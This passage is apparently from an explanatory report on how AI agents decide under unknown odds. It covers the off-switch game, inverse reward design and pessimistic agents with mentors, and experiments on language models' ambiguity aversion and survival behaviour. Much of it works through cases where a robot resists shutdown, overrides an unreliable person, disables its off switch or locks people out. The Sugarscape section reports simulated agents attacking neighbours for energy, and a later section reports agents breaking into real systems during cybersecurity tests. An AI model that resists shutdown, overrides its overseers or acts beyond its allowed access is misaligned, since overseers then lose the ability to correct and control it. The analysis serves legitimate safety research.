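Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free evidence, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is worth taking.

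But people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 8e, so the robot defers only if e is below 25 percent. If the robot is 90 percent sure the action is good, it defers only if e is below about 5 percent. People would sometimes want the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

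In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn what a person wants from her past choices, such as which risotto recipes she prefers. They prove that when she sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot will stay under her control only if it tracks its uncertainty about her preferences instead of relying on a single best guess. Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), adds that people can seem less reliable than they are. Someone who has to choose between two options she cannot compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the robot may take this for a mistake. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" avoids the problem.

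In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if the robot has other ways to learn what the person wants, it might disable the off switch, find out, and decide for itself. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot may also do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person, if each of them knows something the other does not. For example, a robot that has detected a gas leak might expect an operator who doesn't know about the leak to stop it from closing a valve.

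### Replacing the odds with a range

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest, as future work, looking for robot behavior that holds up against many kinds of human decision. The following calculation, which is not from their paper, applies the worst-case and minimax regret rules to a robot that knows only that its action is worth between −5 and 10.

| Choice | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
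| Act without asking | −5 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 10 |
| Defer to a person who is always right | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who may err either way | −5 | 10 |

If the person is always right, an AI that uses minimax regret defers to her. An AI that uses the worst-case rule rates deferring and switching itself off equally, even though deferring is never worse and may be better.

Suppose the person might approve a harmful action or block a useful one, and the action is worth between −5 and 10. Under the worst-case rule, the robot switches itself off. Under minimax regret, it acts without asking, because acting can lose at most 5, while the person might block an action worth 10. If the action is instead worth between −10 and 5, the largest regrets are 10 for acting, 5 for switching off and 10 for deferring, so the robot switches itself off under both rules. A robot that follows minimax regret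 therefore overrides an unreliable person when it could lose more by being stopped than by acting wrongly.

This result assumes that the robot knows nothing about how often the person errs. If it knows that her chance of error is at most e, deferring has a largest average regret of 10e with the original range, so the robot defers if e is below 50 percent. If the action is worth between −1 and 10, and so could do little harm, the robot defers only if e is below 10 percent. Under the stricter worst-case rule, the robot switches itself off if there is any chance that the person will permit a harmful action.

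The worst-case rule's apparent safety here depends on switching off being worth 0. Switching off can do harm, though: a car that shuts down on a highway could cause a crash. If switching off is worth −8 and the planned action is still worth between −5 and 10, even the worst result of acting is better than switching off. Under both rules, the robot then acts without asking an unreliable person. A cautious robot may therefore resist shutdown if it expects something terrible to happen once it is off.

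### Doubting the stated goal

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies caution to the goal itself. The robot treats the reward function it is given as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind, which may not include every situation the robot will meet.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. On those maps, a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior as one with none. The robot should therefore treat both as equally plausible.

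The robot samples plausible reward functions and chooses the route whose lowest score across them is highest. Suppose each ordinary step scores −1. The route around the lava takes 10 ordinary steps, while a shortcut takes 4 ordinary steps and one step across the lava, which could score anything from −20 to 5. The shortcut could score as low as −24, so the robot goes around and scores −10.

In simulations, robots that planned this way entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. Both kinds did worse when software first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the software could mistake lava for the target.

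Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer had never mentioned gold. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer further questions. Minimax regret may be better than the worst-case rule for deciding what to ask. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) reports simulations in which an agent using minimax regret asked much more informative questions than one using the worst-case rule and lost far less by its choices. The minimax-regret agent asked nothing about most of the 1,000 combinations of situation and action, and asked up to eight questions about a few that mattered a great deal.

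Worst-case planning over possible goals has another weakness, similar to the harbor problem. Each reward function has an arbitrary zero point, and moving it can change the robot's choice. If designers score the robot's starting position as zero under every reward function, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If they instead score continuing its task as zero, it continues unless stopping is better under every plausible goal. Uncertainty about the goal therefore leads to restraint only if designers set the zero point at a restrained option.

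Asking questions also helps only if the answers come in time. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if the range of possible goals is wide enough and the agent cannot learn which is right, any plan may lose half of the achievable value. Even if people can correct the agent later, it may already have made an irreversible choice. In the two-door example, an agent that must choose before anyone tells it which outcome they want may choose the wrong door.

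### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent can also be uncertain about how the world works. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world, possibly infinitely many, and updates these probabilities as it learns. It lists the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

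Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person, who can choose actions for it. Before each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to its beliefs. The mentor decides if following the mentor looks better than the worst case of the agent's own plan by more than a random margin. The mentor also decides if every plan the agent could make has a worst-case value of zero.

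Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except on a step the mentor chooses, is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the probability the agent initially gives the true model, and c is how likely it initially considers a "doomsday" version relative to the true model. The doomsday version is identical to the true model until E happens, and gives no reward from then on. If the agent considers it a hundredth as likely, c is 0.01.

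In the proof, no evidence can distinguish the two models until E happens, so the doomsday model stays on the agent's list if β is high enough. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or lets the mentor decide.

Designers don't have to describe E, which could be the agent disabling its own off switch, or know that it would be bad. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w and c are both 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires β to be above 99.9999 percent. If the mentor makes all the decisions at first and w rises to 0.5, a β of 99.995 percent is enough.

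The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. The models the agent considers at the start must include both the true model and its doomsday version, and including the latter requires that the agent's models be able to detect E. The real rewards must always stay above some positive minimum. The theorem does not cover disasters that the mentor causes or repeats of something that has already happened.

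The agent also has serious drawbacks. Cohen and Hutter say that nobody could run it except with a very simple set of models. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent would probably not be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor chose the decisive step. But they prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent can learn to prefer the first. However, they give no limit on how long this learning takes.

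*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies how an agent with a mentor can avoid catastrophe over a fixed number of steps. Even an agent that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps. The paper therefore looks for agents whose total risk beyond the mentor's approaches zero as the planned number of steps grows.

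Cohen and Hutter's agent defers largely because they designed it to judge its mentor more generously than itself. It judges its own plans by the worst model on its list but the mentor's by a model drawn at random. If it judged both by the worst model, its own plan would already have the best worst-case result, so it would have almost no reason to ask for help, except when all its plans might earn nothing.

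They also argue informally that pessimism would discourage the agent from seizing the keyboard on which people enter its rewards. The agent cannot be sure whether its goal is to maximize the numbers entered or the satisfaction of the people typing them, and seizing the keyboard would go badly if its goal is the second. They accept that this argument needs a more rigorous proof.

### When the truth is outside every model

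The world is probably too complicated for any agent to model exactly in advance, partly because it contains the agent and others like it. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents in this position. AXRP (2021), a podcast, credits it to Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alex Appel.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open by allowing a set of probability distributions. The agent assumes the least favorable distribution in the set, much as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. It can still assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses when it has grounds for them.

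The main difference is how the agent learns. In the two-urn example, a cautious agent refuses a good bet once it finds out which urn the coin selected. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts what its plan would have earned with the other urn. Averaged over both urns, the bet is still worth 1, so the agent sticks to its plan and has no reason to pay to avoid the information.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that agents can learn well from such partial hypotheses. Regret is the gap between the agent's result and the best result it could have guaranteed if it had known a correct hypothesis from the start. In one class of repeated tasks, total regret over T attempts grows roughly as √T, so making four times as many attempts roughly halves the average regret per attempt. The upper limit on regret for an earlier method grew faster, roughly as T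 to the power 2/3. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and whether a fast algorithm could achieve the same growth is an open problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines computational efficiency for simpler repeated choices.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent of this kind. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one that pays out 30 percent of the time and one that pays out 70 percent of the time. In a risky world, the 70 percent machine also occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The ordinary Bayesian agents start with an estimate of how likely the world is to be risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent leaves that probability unspecified.

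| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong odds and no better than one with the right odds. When the world was almost certainly safe, its median regret was about 100 times higher because it kept avoiding the better machine. So far the agent can handle only small problems without long chains of actions.

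### When people are the uncertain part

Appel and Kosoy's first example of a possible use is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but only a set of probabilities can describe people's behavior, which may also depend on how the robot has treated them. The robot would plan for the least convenient thing people might do. This may give it a reason to restrict them, even if it doesn't assume they are hostile.

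Suppose the robot has to carry boiling soup across a kitchen, and someone might walk in. Crossing at once brings a loss of 10 if they collide and no loss if nobody comes. Waiting for a safe moment brings a loss of 2, and locking the door first brings a loss of 1. An agent that put the chance of a collision at 5 percent would cross at once, for an average loss of 0.5. A robot following either the worst-case rule or the minimax regret rule would lock the door.

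Suppose the robot is also unsure how much people mind being locked out, so the loss from locking the door could be anywhere from 1 to 6. Waiting then has the lowest worst-case loss and the lowest maximum regret, both 2, so both rules favor waiting. Uncertainty about what people value thus gives the robot a reason to hold back, even though uncertainty about their behavior gave it a reason to control them.

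As with the agent that faced a rival, this restraint depends on waiting being safe. If someone could walk into the robot even while it waits, waiting could also lead to a loss of 10, and under both rules the robot would again choose to lock the door. An AI might therefore be very unsure about its own goals and still decide that leaving people free is the greater risk.

Designers may not want an AI's obedience to depend on such comparisons. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions strict priority, so that no amount of success at a task can make up for evading shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also shows that a small set of built-in values can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in a one-step version of the off-switch game.

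Giving obedience to shutdown instructions strict priority over an AI's other goals creates its own problem under uncertainty. The AI might abandon useful work to slightly raise the chance of receiving those instructions, or even try to take control of the communication lines that carry them. Designers could give priority only to instructions that the AI has already received, but then it might do better at its task by preventing any from arriving.

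## How do today's AI systems behave when the odds are unknown?

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Developers do not build general-purpose AI models to follow the worst-case rule, minimax regret or any other rule for deep uncertainty. How a model behaves when the odds are unknown is a by-product of its training, so researchers have to discover it by experiment.

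### Language models and Ellsberg's urns

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models sixteen questions from psychology. One used a version of Ellsberg's puzzle in which one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds the two colors in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn whichever color wins. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered 100 times, and all 400 answers followed the human pattern.

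Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so they are several generations old. Asking a model the same question 100 times is also more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 100 people.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested only small open models, giving them a choice between two urns. The known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn held 50 balls in an unspecified mix, and a red ball from either won the same prize. The study varied the wording, the prize and the order of the options. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more consistently than people do. One version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent, but its choices mostly followed the order in which the options appeared.

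When the small Qwen3 model that Tak and colleagues studied most closely was given the odds and could reason before answering, it accepted gambles almost exactly when their average payoff beat the sure amount. So although it avoided the unknown urn, it was not averse to risk in general. Adjusting its internal activations toward sadness made it choose the known urn less often, as sadness does in people, while describing sadness in the prompt made it choose that urn slightly more often.

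Even unanimous answers do not show how strong the preference is. With equal prizes, a model that gives red a one-half chance in both urns loses nothing by choosing the known one. Suppose the known urn pays $30 and the unknown urn pays $31. The known urn is worth $15 on average, and the unknown urn is worth anything from $0 to $31. A model that assumes even odds should switch to the unknown urn. A model that follows minimax regret should also switch, because its largest average regret is $16 with the known urn and $15 with the unknown one. A model that follows the worst-case rule would stay with the known urn however large the other prize became. Tak and colleagues kept the prizes equal, so their models could have been following the worst-case rule or breaking a tie.

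In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on similar urns and measured how closely their choices followed expected utility. The method assumes that a model has a single set of probabilities, so it cannot test for a dislike of unknown odds.

### How stable are the answers?

A change in wording can affect a model's choice more than a change in the odds. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) described the same choices as gains or as losses, with 120 runs for each wording. When the models had no background information, all six chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. GPT-4.1 chose it every time under the gain wording and 38 percent of the time under the loss wording. Four cards of information reduced GPT-4.1's gap from 62 points to 4, but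 GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 60 to 66. A town that asked such a model about a sea wall might get different advice depending on whether it described the houses saved or the houses lost.

Models may also recognize a famous experiment and reproduce the expected result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option almost every time, whether the options were worded as gains or as losses (about 155 to 160 answers per condition). The usual difference between the two wordings appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Ellsberg's urns are famous too, so the models' unanimous answers to his question may partly reflect what they have read about it.

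Other evidence suggests that models do have lasting differences. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models by their willingness to take risks, and for five of them the ranking hardly changed across three tasks. But a model can take more risks than others in every task and still make inconsistent choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When asked which of two sales leads to call first, a model would pick an 80 percent chance of a $300 job over a 20 percent chance of a $1,400 job, but when asked what each lead was worth, it would put the higher price on the second. The experiment stated the odds, so unknown odds cannot explain the inconsistency.

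### Survival in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, studied whether models gather resources, which questions about urns do not test. They used a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents live on resources scattered across a grid. Eight language models controlled the agents. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and finding an energy source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbor and take its energy. The basic prompt explained these actions but did not tell the agents to survive or give them any other goal.

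Agents running GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those running GPT-4o continued. In another test with abundant energy, most GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced soon after they had enough energy to do so, but a minority built up much larger reserves first.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. In some trials they added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

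| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy, without the game sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the game sentence and in one of six with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop is evidence of a genuine survival instinct in the trials without the sentence. But the sentence may just have changed the kind of story the model was continuing.

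In a further test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. Almost all did so when the path was safe. When the path crossed lethal poison, only a third of the GPT-4o agents carried on, but all those running GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Turning back is weak evidence of a survival instinct because, as with the AI that fetches coffee, an agent that dies on the way cannot finish its task. Masumori and Ikegami warn that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent trials.

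### The experiment that is missing

Masumori and Ikegami varied the amount of energy, its location, the dangers and the wording, but not how predictable the energy supply was. The urn experiments compared known odds with unknown ones but gave the models nothing to gather. So none of these experiments tests whether deep uncertainty makes an AI accumulate more resources or take them from others.

Researchers could test this with three versions of one world, each with the same average supply of energy:

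- Deliveries arrive on a fixed schedule.
- Each delivery has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the agents know this.
- Each delivery has a 20 percent chance of failing, but the agents know only that some deliveries fail.

Larger deliveries in the second and third versions would make up for the missed ones. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of ordinary risk, and comparing the last two would show the effect of not knowing the odds. The runs would have to be short so that the agents couldn't learn the failure rate from experience.

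An agent that knows the odds can work out when to stop saving. If its reserve covers two missed deliveries, it runs out only when three in a row fail, and any given three have a 0.8 percent chance of all failing. An agent that doesn't know the odds and follows the worst-case rule has no such stopping point, so it should save more if it gives up little by doing so.

Researchers would also need to record whether agents collected unclaimed energy or took it from others, since taking it from others would be closer to resource control. Six trials would be too few. Researchers would need about 90 runs per condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise in attacks from 50 to 70 percent, and they should repeat the test with several wordings.

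### When the surroundings might be real

Some AI agents have already faced serious uncertainty about whether they were acting in a simulation or the real world. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that their surroundings were real.

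A robust planner would have taken that possibility into account without having to decide whether it was true. Suppose stopping to check carries a loss of 1, while attacking carries no loss in a simulation but a loss of 100 if the target is real. An agent that minimizes expected loss should stop unless it puts the chance that the target is real below 1 percent. An agent that follows the worst-case or minimax regret rule should stop if there is any chance that the target is real.

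Several times, one of the models saw signs that it was on the real internet and noted that its next step would advance the task whether or not it was. This was robust planning in a narrow sense, but it ignored the harm the step would do to other people if the internet was real. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, so the incidents are evidence of recklessness in pursuing a task, not of a general drive for power.

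### Training an agent to avoid large regrets

Developers can use minimax regret to choose the situations an AI agent trains in. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020 with an algorithm called PAIRED. A program designs training environments, such as mazes, and two agents try to solve them. The program looks for mazes where the second agent scores much higher than the first, because the gap estimates the first agent's regret. The first agent then trains on those mazes. This method discourages impossible mazes, since both agents fail them and the gap is zero.

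*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such training can stop agents from learning the wrong goal. In one test, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse might learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in 1 maze out of 1,000, a mouse that always goes to the corner still succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, so training for the best average result barely penalizes the mistake. But its regret in the unusual maze is as large as possible, so a designer looking for mazes with high regret will keep producing mazes of that kind.

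Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent can see the whole maze and its largest expected regret is close to the minimum, it will perform nearly as well as possible in any mix of the mazes covered. Training for the best worst-case score gives no such guarantee, because if one maze is impossible, every agent has the same worst score, however well it does in the others.

The experiments tested the idea on three kinds of puzzle, varying the share of training mazes that revealed the difference between the right goal and the wrong one from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. With ordinary training on random mazes, agents learned the wrong goal when this share was below about 10 percent in two of the puzzles and below about 1 percent in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner puzzle, all the regret-based methods worked at 1 percent, and some worked at lower shares.

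The methods often failed when the revealing mazes were too rare for the designer to find. The most capable version worked at every nonzero share of these mazes tested, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. In most real tasks, developers would have to estimate that score.

Poor estimates of regret caused the worst failure, in a puzzle where the mouse collects keys to open chests. The revealing mazes had many keys and few chests, so agents rarely scored high in them by chance. One regret-based method treated the best score so far as the best possible, so it underestimated the regret in those mazes and did worse than ordinary training.

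Agents trained this way do not necessarily use minimax regret in their own decisions. The training is meant to make them better at pursuing whatever goal their designers reward, including a goal that involves power over people. It also relies on designers to give the right reward in unusual situations, and they may be unable to do so for something they never considered, like the lava in the inverse reward design example.
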